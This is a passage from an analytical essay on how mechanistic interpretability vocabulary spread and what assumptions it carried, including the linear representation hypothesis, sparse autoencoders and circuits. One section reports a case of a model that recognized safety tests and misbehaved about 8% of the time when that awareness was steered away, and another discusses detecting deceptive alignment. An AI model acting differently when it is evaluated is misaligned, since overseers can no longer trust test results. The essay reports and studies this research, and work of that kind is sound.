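1. Collect the full text of every main-programme paper from the five conferences since 2017, with workshop papers and preprints in separate groups. Match different versions of the same work, so that a preprint and the later conference paper don't count twice.
2. For each term and year, find the papers that contain it.
3. Take a random sample of those papers and have two people label the sense of the term in each one, without seeing each other's labels. Discuss the disagreements, and report how many there were.
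4. Use the sample to estimate how many papers use the term in the interpretability sense, and divide by the total number of papers that year.

Suppose 1,000 papers from one year contain the word "circuit", and 50 in a random sample of 200 use it for part of a trained neural network. The estimate for the whole year is then 250 papers, plus or minus about 60. The people labelling the sample could also record whether each paper uses "circuit" to mean weights between neurons, as in 2020, or the parts that mattered when researchers disabled others, as in the later studies.

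"Feature" would be the hardest term to count, because almost every machine-learning paper contains it. If "input variable" or "activation" could replace it without changing the claim, the author is using the ordinary sense. If the author writes that a model represents a feature, or that a layer holds more features than neurons, the word has its newer meaning. The count would also have to mark cases where "feature" refers to a unit of a sparse autoencoder. Otherwise, the switch to "latent" for these units in 2024 could look like a decline in interest.

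Counting citations of "Zoom In" or "Toy Models of Superposition" would be quicker, but authors tend to stop citing a term's source once the term is well known. The count would therefore level off just as the term became common. Faulty references, such as the one that gives the Alignment Forum a volume number, would cause further gaps in the count.

When a language model writes much of a paper, its training data affects the choice of words. A rise in the use of "superposition" or "monosemantic" in 2026 might partly reflect that data, so a careful count would have to report papers with a lot of AI-written text separately.

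## Whether the shared terms helped researchers work together

If the shared terms helped researchers work together, separate groups should have taken up the same problem, compared their results and been able to say exactly where they disagreed. A count of papers could show only how many researchers used the terms.

The groups could work together without all meaning the same thing by a word. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how amateurs and professionals cooperated at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. A dead bird in the collection meant one thing to a birdwatcher and another to a biologist, but both could use it. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, usually by giving it a more exact meaning, while everyone still recognizes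 it. A word like "superposition" could work the same way, as long as people notice when their exact meanings differ.

### Superposition as a shared problem

The best example of coordination is the research on superposition. In May 2023, Olah wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team at Anthropic was concentrating on resolving superposition. Sharkey's group had already posted its early results on sparse autoencoders, and the first two full papers followed that autumn. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to Anthropic's results, all from 2024, including work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the open-source research group EleutherAI. Several laboratories had therefore taken up the same problem and the same tool within about two years of "Toy Models of Superposition".

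*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents this sequence, in which a hypothesis led to experiments on toy networks and then to a tool for real ones, as a model for research. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues also praise the researchers for borrowing from compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics that reconstructs a mostly zero signal from a few measurements. They say the tool reached mainstream interpretability research in under a year, but "about a year" would be more accurate, since "Toy Models" appeared in September 2022 and the two papers in autumn 2023.

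Greenspan and her co-authors, several of them physicists, had a reason to choose a success story, because they want to repeat the sequence with renormalisation, a set of physics methods for describing a system at different scales. They propose a corresponding new toy model and new tool. But their proposal is also some evidence that the vocabulary helps people cooperate, because they could explain what they wanted to build by comparing it to two things interpretability researchers already knew.

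The same paper includes a complaint about the word "feature", much like Smith's. The word meant a direction in the input in the toy model, but a learned direction in the activations in a sparse autoencoder. The two may not match, so using the same word for both made the step from one to the other look smaller than it was.

Researchers found it harder to compare results than to agree on a problem. The first studies of sparse autoencoders used different models and different ways of judging latents, so their scores could not be compared. Laboratories later competed on a common measure: how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this research and came to regret how it had measured progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that it had improved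 the scores without knowing what a given error meant or how low the error needed to be.

The groups had coordinated successfully on a number, but for a while they learned little from it. The team learned more from testing predictions. It had expected a classifier that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model can recall facts about a person.

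Researchers also sometimes stated their disagreements precisely, as when Chan separated polysemanticity from superposition, or when researchers switched from "feature" to "latent". Another disagreement concerned the word "illusion". Researchers had found directions in a model's activations that affected its output when they intervened on them but otherwise had no clear role. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, one group called this an illusion, while another replied that such effects result naturally from how the model arranges its representations, and so reveal something true about it. Both sides could describe the same experiment and say what they disagreed about.

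The largest joint effort was the review "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", which had 29 authors from 19 organisations, including Mor Geva, who had also co-written a study of older NLP research on interpretability. According to the review's list of contributions, Sharkey managed the project, coordinated the other contributors and reconciled their views where necessary. The foundation Schmidt Sciences paid for the work. A common vocabulary probably made Sharkey's job easier, but it did not produce agreement on everything. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field still lacks good answers about which goals to pursue, how to judge success, and how to define interpretability.

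### The older community's complaints

Saphra and Wiegreffe give a less flattering history. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, and they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. Two years later, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in the machine-learning community, which then focused mostly on image recognition. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any ACL conference.

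Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from them. The distinction made sense for work on images, but when his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already studying neurons, attention heads and directions, often with similar aims.

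In 2023, as the newer community began to publish at conferences, members of the older one complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing, which means training simple classifiers on a model's activations. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a new paper important but wrote that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Michael Saxon complained about people who study language models without engaging with ACL papers, though he partly blamed policies that made it harder for young researchers to post their work early.

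Saphra and Wiegreffe cite five such critics from 2023, which shows irritation but not how often new papers overlooked old ones. The two come from the older community themselves, although they thank Olah and Nanda for discussing the history with them. The paper Belinkov criticized, which introduced "representation engineering", is also an awkward example because it presented its approach as an alternative to the study of neurons and circuits. Some of the web publications credited earlier work. Elhage and colleagues traced superposition to research on word vectors, and Turner's forum post named the academic paper on steering vectors as its closest relative.

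The separation probably did cause problems. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a good score did not show that a model had learned anything. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. The newer community had to learn much the same lesson about sparse autoencoders, partly from Anthropic's own check in 2023 and more fully from Heap and colleagues in 2025.

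New names can make this kind of repetition more likely, because someone who searches for the new term may miss papers that use the old one. The table pairs some newer terms, and two related methods, with their closest older counterparts.

| Newer term | Older relative | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | Entangled representation | The newer term describes what one neuron responds to. The older one describes a whole representation that mixes a few underlying factors, such as shape and colour. |
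| Superposition | Sparse coding, compressed sensing | The older terms refer to ways of recovering a sparse signal. Superposition is a claim about how trained networks store features. |
| Circuit | Analysis of single neurons and attention heads | A circuit includes the ways in which the parts affect one another. |
| Sparse autoencoder | Probe | A researcher decides in advance what a probe should look for and usually needs labelled examples. An autoencoder needs neither. |
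| Steering vector | Analogies between word vectors | The older method does arithmetic on a fixed list of vectors. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. |
| Activation patching | Causal mediation analysis | The basic operation is the same. The older term also brings a theory of direct and indirect effects. |

The complaint about reinvention is strongest for activation patching, the general method behind the path patching in the indirect-object study. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda traced the technique to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had used it on neural networks in 2020. One of these groups was studying gender bias in language models and called its method causal mediation analysis.

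The complaint is weaker for "circuit" and "superposition". NLP researchers had already described attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the discovery of induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together and, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, excited the older community. "Superposition" suggested a cause for something that others had only observed. The difference between "polysemantic" and "entangled" also matters in practice because, as Chan complained, the usual methods for disentangling representations are not designed for superposition.

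### What "mechanistic interpretability" came to mean

The name of the field has changed more than most of the terms within it. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- **Narrow technical.** Research that discovers the causal steps inside a network that lead from its input to its output.
- **Broad technical.** Any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
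- **Narrow cultural.** Research by members of the community that grew up around Olah's work and the forums on AI safety.
- **Broad cultural.** All research on interpreting AI models, and language models in particular.

An NLP researcher with no ties to the newer community might train a probe to detect verb tense without intervening in the model. The study would be mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it uses activations, and in the broad cultural sense because it is about interpretability. It would not be mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, because it makes no causal claim, or in the narrow cultural sense, because its author is outside the community. Two people who agree on everything in the study could therefore still disagree about whether it is mechanistic.

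Some researchers want an even stricter technical meaning that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would fail this test because they account for how a model continues a repeated pattern, but not for how it recognizes the repetition or turns the result into a prediction.

The looser meanings came into use early. In his 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and taste in research. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper on editing facts that he thought it came from. NLP researchers later adopted the name, partly to show that they were part of the same conversation. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this made the two communities look more united than they were. They contrast it with earlier disputes among NLP researchers over whether attention patterns explain a model's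 output. Those disputes took place in shared venues and helped produce a useful distinction between faithful explanations, which match what the model does, and plausible ones, which people find convincing.

In late 2025 the name faced a challenge from within the newer community. Nanda's team announced that it was giving up its goal of nearly complete reverse-engineering in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, test its progress on concrete tasks, and use the simplest method that worked. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it often recognized that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model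 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines "mechanistic" as being about a model's internals and "interpretability" as being about understanding or explaining its behaviour. These are separate questions, which gives four kinds of research:

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the model's internals** | Tracing a circuit | Steering a model so that it stops recognizing tests |
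| **Does not use them** | Reading the reasoning that a model writes out | Ordinary machine learning |

The team had previously worked in the top left cell and now wanted to work in every cell except the bottom right. It said the new programme was not really mechanistic interpretability, but considered the question unimportant. It also argued that sparse autoencoders had never fitted the term's original meaning, because their errors are too large for using them to count as reverse-engineering and because they describe a model's representations rather than its mechanisms.

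Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He calls it ambitious mechanistic interpretability and defines it as fully understanding how neural networks work. He thinks researchers can measure progress towards this, for example by replacing a feature's real activations with the ones its written explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs as well. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

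As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit with circuits from OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The older circuit contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, while the newer ones need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour that he considers roughly as complex. He could compare them because both groups called their results circuits and tested them by disabling everything else. He acknowledges that the comparison is inexact, since OpenAI trained new models to be simple rather than explaining an existing one.

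One reader asked what "ambitious" meant. If it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, he thought the goal was impossible because models are too detailed. If it meant only having better-supported answers than people do now, he saw no reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. The boundary between the two terms is still vague, but using both has at least helped researchers see a disagreement that the single name had hidden. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 workshop partly to encourage this debate.

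The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* (2026) explains to newcomers how usage has changed. "Mech interp" used to mean reverse-engineering a network's representations and mechanisms, which people now call "ambitious mech interp". "Mech interp" now covers any use of a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour, which people used to call "transparency techniques".

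The post warns about older claims, such as the claim that mech interp would let us detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In 2022 this probably meant that we could detect it if researchers could read a network's algorithm in a form that people understand. Someone reading the claim today might think it was about probes or steering vectors, and might judge whether it had come true by whether a probe for deception worked. The probe's result wouldn't settle the original claim, because a probe can succeed or fail without anyone having reverse-engineered the model.

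The Google DeepMind team praised several uses of a model's internals and said only that complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. But a reader who knows only the old meaning might make the opposite mistake and take the team's announcement as an admission that studying internals doesn't work.

The change was less tidy than the post suggests. Nanda's loose description dates from 2022, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found several meanings in use at once in 2024. A text's date is therefore only a rough guide to which meaning it uses, and a reader also has to ask how much understanding the claim requires. When one commenter found it perverse to call linear probes mechanistic, another linked to the posters from the 2026 workshop to show that people use the term that way.

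### Other explanations for the field's growth

The field grew quickly while its vocabulary was spreading, but this alone is weak evidence that the vocabulary helped, because interest in language models may explain much of the growth. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *From Insights to Actions* that the number of interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and its sister conference EMNLP rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout those years. The newer community mostly avoided these conferences, so its terms are unlikely to have caused the increase.

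Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them ideas for research, and the typical respondent sometimes used its concepts in daily work. People who care about interpretability were probably more likely to answer, and the survey had no questions about particular terms. Still, the results suggest that the older community's concepts were useful to outsiders too.

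Money and training also played a part. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at leading universities discussed it over free meals. Tutorials, mentoring programmes and software made it easier to start. In 2024, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people about to begin a PhD which area excited them most. They overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability, though Rush said he was not sure how that had happened.

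Anthropic's influence may be another reason so many groups took up the same problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that its work often becomes the focus of the newer community, citing sparse autoencoders as an example. A long-standing critic of the field, commenting on the announcement from Google DeepMind, blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. That is one person's opinion, but if many groups follow one laboratory, they will work on the same problem and use the same words, even if the words contribute nothing.

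Some of the apparent growth may also come from people renaming what they already did. When an NLP researcher who has studied probes for years starts calling that work mechanistic, a search for the term returns one more paper, though no more research is being done. None of the published counts separates such cases from new work.

Researchers who adopted the word "superposition" usually also got a toy model, a set of tutorials, a method to try and a well-known laboratory's endorsement, so the evidence can't show whether the word itself helped them work together. Nobody has found a similar group to compare them with that had the tools and the funding but not the terms.

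Research on steering comes closest to such a comparison. Researchers never agreed on a name for the field, but the work spread anyway. Wu and colleagues could still compare many of the methods using a common test, which mattered more for comparison here than a common name.

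## Whether the terms carried untested assumptions into the field

A word carries an assumption into a paper when using it commits the author to a claim that the paper neither states nor checks. Suppose an author reports that layer 12 of a model has a feature for sarcasm. If "feature" means any function of the input, as in the 2020 glossary, the author has claimed almost nothing. If it means a direction that the model uses to represent sarcasm, the author has claimed that the direction exists and that the model uses it. The author can check both claims by finding the direction and showing that removing it makes the model worse at handling sarcasm. An author who only writes "we assume that features are directions" hasn't checked the assumption, but has told readers that the result depends on it.

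The same word can therefore pass this test in one paper and fail it in another. When it fails, sometimes nobody had stated the assumption, and sometimes the people who introduced the word stated it clearly but later authors left it out.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described how technical terms can mislead readers. Suggestive terms, such as "thought vector", also have an everyday meaning, so readers may accept the connotations without an argument. Overloaded terms have a precise meaning that people stretch to cover something else. "Deconvolution" originally meant undoing a mathematical operation called convolution, but in deep learning it came to mean a different operation. Lipton and Steinhardt saw no easy fix, because once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse some readers whether they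 keep the word or replace it.

The term "monosemantic" implies that a unit has a meaning at all. Lewis Smith found three senses of "feature" in common use. Some researchers have tried to fix this ambiguity by switching to "latent", but many papers now use both words for the same thing.

### Original caveats and later definitions

The people who introduced the terms were mostly careful. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and meant them partly as advice on how to think about networks. They noted that researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features, and wrote only that polysemantic neurons "seem to result" from superposition. Elhage and colleagues warned that treating features as directions "isn't a trivial claim". They presented superposition as one explanation for polysemantic neurons, and thought it very unclear which of their results would carry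 over from toy networks to real ones.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lacks much of this caution. It defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts" and cites *Feature Visualization* for the definition. *Feature Visualization* had compared single neurons with random directions but had not settled which were the better unit of analysis.

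The survey also changes the meaning of "polysemantic". It calls a feature monosemantic if one neuron represents it, and polysemantic if a combination of neurons does. In the 2020 sense, a direction that responds only to Arabic script isn't polysemantic, even if it involves many neurons. Elsewhere Naseem credits sparse autoencoders with discovering "monosemantic features". But an autoencoder's directions usually combine many neurons, so most of those features would be polysemantic by the survey's definition.

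The survey calls superposition a hypothesis, but its abstract lists "the superposition hypothesis" among the field's key challenges, which it can be only if it is true. Sawant and Krejčí are similarly inconsistent. They describe polysemantic neurons as "a direct consequence of superposition", as if the matter were settled, then begin the next paragraph with "The superposition hypothesis". Chan had already explained that polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues had demonstrated another cause.

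The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, that polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it, and that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition. Yet an earlier section gives superposition as a reason for polysemantic neurons without that caveat, which shows that authors who know the caveat can still omit it when they are writing about something else.

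These three surveys are chosen examples, so they show that caveats get lost but not how often. Short definitions leave little room for caveats, and all three surveys cite the original papers, where readers could find the missing ones. Still, many newcomers learn the vocabulary from surveys, so a caveat missing there probably matters more than one missing from a specialist paper.

### The linear representation hypothesis

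The assumption behind most of these definitions is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues state it as a formula. If features 1 and 2 have the directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, and are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

and so on for any further features. With directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and strengths of 2 and 5, the vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Only this last step has to be linear. Working out from the pixels of an image how strongly "cat" is present is almost certainly a nonlinear calculation.

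*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some concepts as directions. In the strong version, directions are the best description of every concept, so an activation vector is approximately a sum of features and nothing else. The weak version is enough to justify looking for a direction, but a researcher who claims that a list of directions explains a whole layer needs the strong version.

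Elhage and colleagues based their argument for the hypothesis partly on how networks are built. Most of a network's computation is multiplying by weights and adding, which lets a later neuron easily pick out a direction. They thought nonlinear representations were possible but generally inefficient. They also pointed out that anyone who hopes to reverse-engineer a network needs some way to break its activations into parts, which is a good reason to want the hypothesis to be true but not evidence for it.

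Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Linear probes detect many concepts, steering along a single direction often changes a model's output in the intended way, and sparse autoencoders find directions that people can interpret. But these methods are designed to find directions, so they can't show how much of a model's activity takes some other form. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are linear and rarely active.

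They add that some newer types of autoencoder rely on a further assumption, that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. These autoencoders keep only the strongest activations, or only those above a threshold. A paper that never uses the word "feature" can still rely on all of these assumptions because of the tool it uses.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute because, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. For example, the activations of the network trained on Othello look nonlinear if the feature is the colour of the piece on a square, but linear if it is whether that piece belongs to the player about to move. In that case, the new choice of features led to a prediction that could have failed. But the hypothesis predicts nothing if researchers can keep redefining the features until some direction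 fits.

### Days in a circle and tokens in layers

Joshua Engels and colleagues found a clear exception to the idea that every feature is a single direction. They first titled their 2024 paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear", which describes the finding more exactly.

Researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around the circle. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). They have the same position on the first axis, so that axis alone can't distinguish them. The two axes aren't independent features either, since a day's position on one leaves at most two possibilities for the other.

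Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The circle suits this task because counting forward two days means turning by two-sevenths of a full circle, which leads from Monday to Wednesday and from Saturday to Monday. When they changed the activations to a different day's position on the circle, the answers tended to change accordingly, so the models were using the circle for the calculation.

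Treating the circle as seven one-dimensional features in superposition, like the pentagon in the toy model, describes the days' positions correctly but doesn't explain their order. The five features in the toy model were unrelated, so any order around the pentagon would have worked equally well. The days are in calendar order, and the calculation depends on that order.

The circle counts against the unqualified claim that features are directions, the version of the linear representation hypothesis that later definitions repeat. It doesn't refute every version, because it lies in an ordinary plane and a model can still add it to other features. Elhage and colleagues had already included an appendix on multidimensional features in 2022.

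Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more radical exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running memory, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks marked each token's place in the sequence by the size of its vector rather than its direction. The researchers called these encodings "onion representations" because one has to peel off the layers in order.

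In a made-up example, a network stores a sequence of three tokens as a single number. X is +1 and O is −1, and the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results. The sequence X, O, X becomes 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. This is positive, so the first token is X. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, which is negative, so the second token is O. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, which is positive, so the third is X. All three tokens lie along the same direction, so a probe that measures a position along a direction can't isolate the second token.

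The larger networks in the same study did have linear representations. The study refutes the claim that networks always use directions, but its task was artificial and its networks weren't transformers, so it doesn't show how often large language models use other kinds of representation.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith (August 2024) argued in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that interpretability researchers were relying on more assumptions than they acknowledged. He uses "atom" for a direction that has a specific function in the model. Under the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, a network does nothing except manipulate atoms. Many researchers who used sparse autoencoders also made what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom stands for something a person can understand in isolation.

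Together, these two ideas imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Either could be false even if the other is true. A network might work entirely with atoms that mean nothing to people, or it might represent understandable concepts in a format more complicated than directions.

One of Smith's objections, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without representing that rule anywhere. A chess program that ranks moves by searching through many possible continuations, rather than by applying an explicit rule, might regularly bring its queen out early although nothing inside it represents that aim. Smith calls such a representation tacit. One reader concluded that the goals of AI agents are probably tacit too, which would make them much harder to find. Researchers might then search for a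 "goal feature" and find nothing, even though the agent reliably pursued the goal.

Smith later thought that a different objection was probably always fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. Saying that the feature has that meaning only moves the problem to a smaller part of the model. He therefore recommends first working out what a part does, then using that to decide what it represents.

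Readers of the post disagreed about how to test the hypothesis. One thought that existing methods couldn't distinguish a network without atoms from one whose atoms people can't understand. Another asked whether any experiment could, even in principle. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the model of atoms would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and gave the paper by Engels and colleagues as an example. He conceded that somebody could probably save the hypothesis with enough complications or a vaguer definition of "feature", which he called a common move.

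He also suggested a test using autoencoders. If a network has one true set of features, a large and well-tuned autoencoder should converge on it. At the time, he knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models, and Leask and colleagues later found none in two language models.

Other evidence from readers was weaker. A co-author of the 2024 study by Daniel Tan and colleagues commented that many concepts had been hard to steer, and took this as a slight reason to doubt that the model represents them linearly, but admitted that the conclusion wasn't rigorous. Bhattarai and Alhanai have since found that steering can also fail when a right direction exists but averaging picks the wrong one.

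One reader asked whether MLP layers, being nonlinear, were an obvious counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. "Toy Models of Superposition" had suggested another, in which these layers mostly perform approximate operations on linear features and the rest is something like noise. He thought people should have been much more suspicious of this idea. But the paper had excited them, and the theory seemed confirmed when autoencoders later found so many interpretable directions.

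Even Smith's post went beyond the evidence in one place, where he called the weak version of the hypothesis well supported. Some readers reacted with a shrug. Smith explained that he had meant only that researchers can often find concepts that a network represents with a direction, and admitted that his phrasing might have claimed more.

In a later review of the post, Smith recalled the strong feature hypothesis as extremely widespread and influential but "very rarely explicitly outlined". He had assumed readers would recognize it without much explanation. He now thought the post should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. He also thought researchers had largely abandoned it and now valued autoencoders more for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

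Smith's account is the best direct evidence that the field shared a hidden assumption. He was well placed to know, since he worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. But the account is one person's recollection, and he was defending his own argument.

The published papers only partly support him. Templeton and colleagues based their work on Claude 3 Sonnet on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, and introduced their method with "If one believes these hypotheses". They also admitted that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations, so they didn't claim that a catalogue of features would explain everything.

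The same paper does show how the word could encourage that belief, because it uses "features" first for the concepts a network represents and soon after for the autoencoder's units.

### In defence of the terms

The main defence is that the early authors stated their claims so that others could test them. The philosophy paper *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) makes this case for the Distill research. It compares the research to biology, where scientists divide an organism into parts, propose a function for each, and revise the proposal when an experiment contradicts it. In their view, researchers don't need to assume beforehand that networks can be divided into parts with separate functions; how far this is possible is an empirical question that they can answer only by trying.

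Kästner and Crook's main evidence is the curve detectors. Olah's team used artificial images with varied colour and fill to rule out the possibility that these neurons responded only to certain curved objects and not to curves in general. The team also rebuilt the circuit by hand. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. The argument is convincing for curve detectors, but they were a favourable case. Success with one group of neurons in an image classifier can't justify a general definition of "circuit" or "feature" for language models.

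Critics also needed the terms, because a named claim made it easier to explain what they had refuted. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a method designed around one-dimensional features, to help find features that aren't one-dimensional. Shi and colleagues turned the assumption behind "circuit" into statistical tests, which the best-known circuits failed.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have gone further and given several of the terms formal definitions. Their framework, causal abstraction, treats an explanation of a network as a simpler program, and specifies when the network counts as running that program. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first adds *a* and *b* and stores the result in a particular group of neurons. The researcher can test this by swapping activations:

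1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 1, and record the activations of those neurons. According to the explanation, they now store 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but insert the recorded activations.
4. Check the answer. If the explanation is right, the network should now give 9 + 3 = 12.

If the neurons actually store *b* + *c*, the recorded value is 6 and the answer is 1 + 6 = 7. A test that compared only final answers couldn't distinguish the two programs, because both always give the right total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit measured only behavioural faithfulness, although their other experiments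 examined some of the steps.

In Geiger's framework, a researcher can state the linear representation hypothesis roughly as the claim that the thing to swap is a direction, or a small set of directions. A polysemantic neuron is roughly one that helps to store several of the program's variables. Researchers who use the terms this way have to say which program they mean and where its variables are, which leaves much less room for a hidden assumption. But this helps only when researchers adopt these definitions, and the surveys show that many people still use the looser ones.

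Precise definitions can also make a claim harder to refute without making it more informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as any geometric structure that passes a causal test. The circle of days is a feature under this definition, so it is no longer a counterexample to the idea that models represent things with features. But if almost any shape can be a feature, learning that a model has features reveals very little about how it works.

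### Explanatory optimism

Interpretability also depends on an assumption about what people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine that a model might use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which people could never understand, even with good explanations and plenty of time. If such concepts determined most of the model's behaviour, nobody could explain it. They use "explanatory optimism" for the belief that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such systems (the strong form) or most of it (the weak form).

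They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they offer no arguments that it is. They also leave it to others to define which systems it covers and what counts as "most", so nobody can test it yet. They set a good example by stating their assumption, though they did so five years after "Zoom In".

There is a little evidence that people can understand the structures inside networks. The neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other puzzled Olah's team at first, but turned out to have a simple purpose. Kästner and Crook argue that scientists who lack a concept can usually invent one, and see little reason to expect structures that people are fundamentally unable to understand. But people notice the puzzles they solve more than the ones they give up on, and the InceptionV1 neurons are in an early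 layer of an image classifier, where features tend to be simple.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are probably right that a complete explanation of a model would require something like the weak form, but more modest projects don't need it. A safety team that wants to know whether a model recognizes when it is being tested needs to understand that one concept, even if most of the others remain obscure.

Some definitions of "feature" exclude concepts that people can't interpret. Naseem, for example, defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. A researcher using this definition could list every feature in a model and leave out the concepts that matter most, without the list looking incomplete. Even *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which defines "concept" to include things people can't describe, uses "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

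### The six terms

The table lists the main assumption that a writer may take on with each term, and what became of it.

| Term | Assumption | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The model represents the property as a direction | Stated in 2020 and 2022, then often forgotten |
| Feature | A full list of features would explain the model | Rarely stated |
| Circuit | The part is separable and has a definite function | Stated as speculative, tested, and often repeated without the results |
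| Polysemantic | Superposition is the cause | Stated with a hedge, then often forgotten |
| Superposition | The layer represents more features than it has dimensions | Stated as a hypothesis, but often treated as a fact |
| Monosemantic | The unit's single meaning shows what the model has learned | Mostly hidden until researchers compared random networks |
| Steering vector | The model represents the concept with that vector | Not part of the definition, but easy to infer |

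"Feature" has the worst record of carrying untested assumptions into the field. It has two rows because its assumptions have different histories. The early papers clearly stated the claim that features are directions, so later authors are to blame for leaving it out. The idea that a model consists entirely of features spread largely without anyone defending it in print. Calling the autoencoder's units "features" as well made this idea look better supported than it was, at least until some researchers began to say "latent" instead.

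"Monosemantic" also carried the hidden assumption that a good description of what a unit responds to reveals something about what the model has learned. Researchers checked whether people or language models could produce such descriptions, but they were slower to question the assumption. Bricken and colleagues deserve some credit for comparing their model with a random one in the paper that did most to popularize the word.

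Researchers have tested the assumption behind "circuit" more directly than any other in the table. Wang and colleagues proposed tests along with their circuit, and others made those tests stricter. Despite the mixed results, Naseem defines circuits as subgraphs that "implement specific algorithmic functions". Naseem's survey also reports that circuit analysis has identified the parts of models responsible for toxic text, but the paper it cites introduced representation engineering as an alternative to studying circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* more cautiously describes a circuit's parts as jointly contributing to a behaviour.

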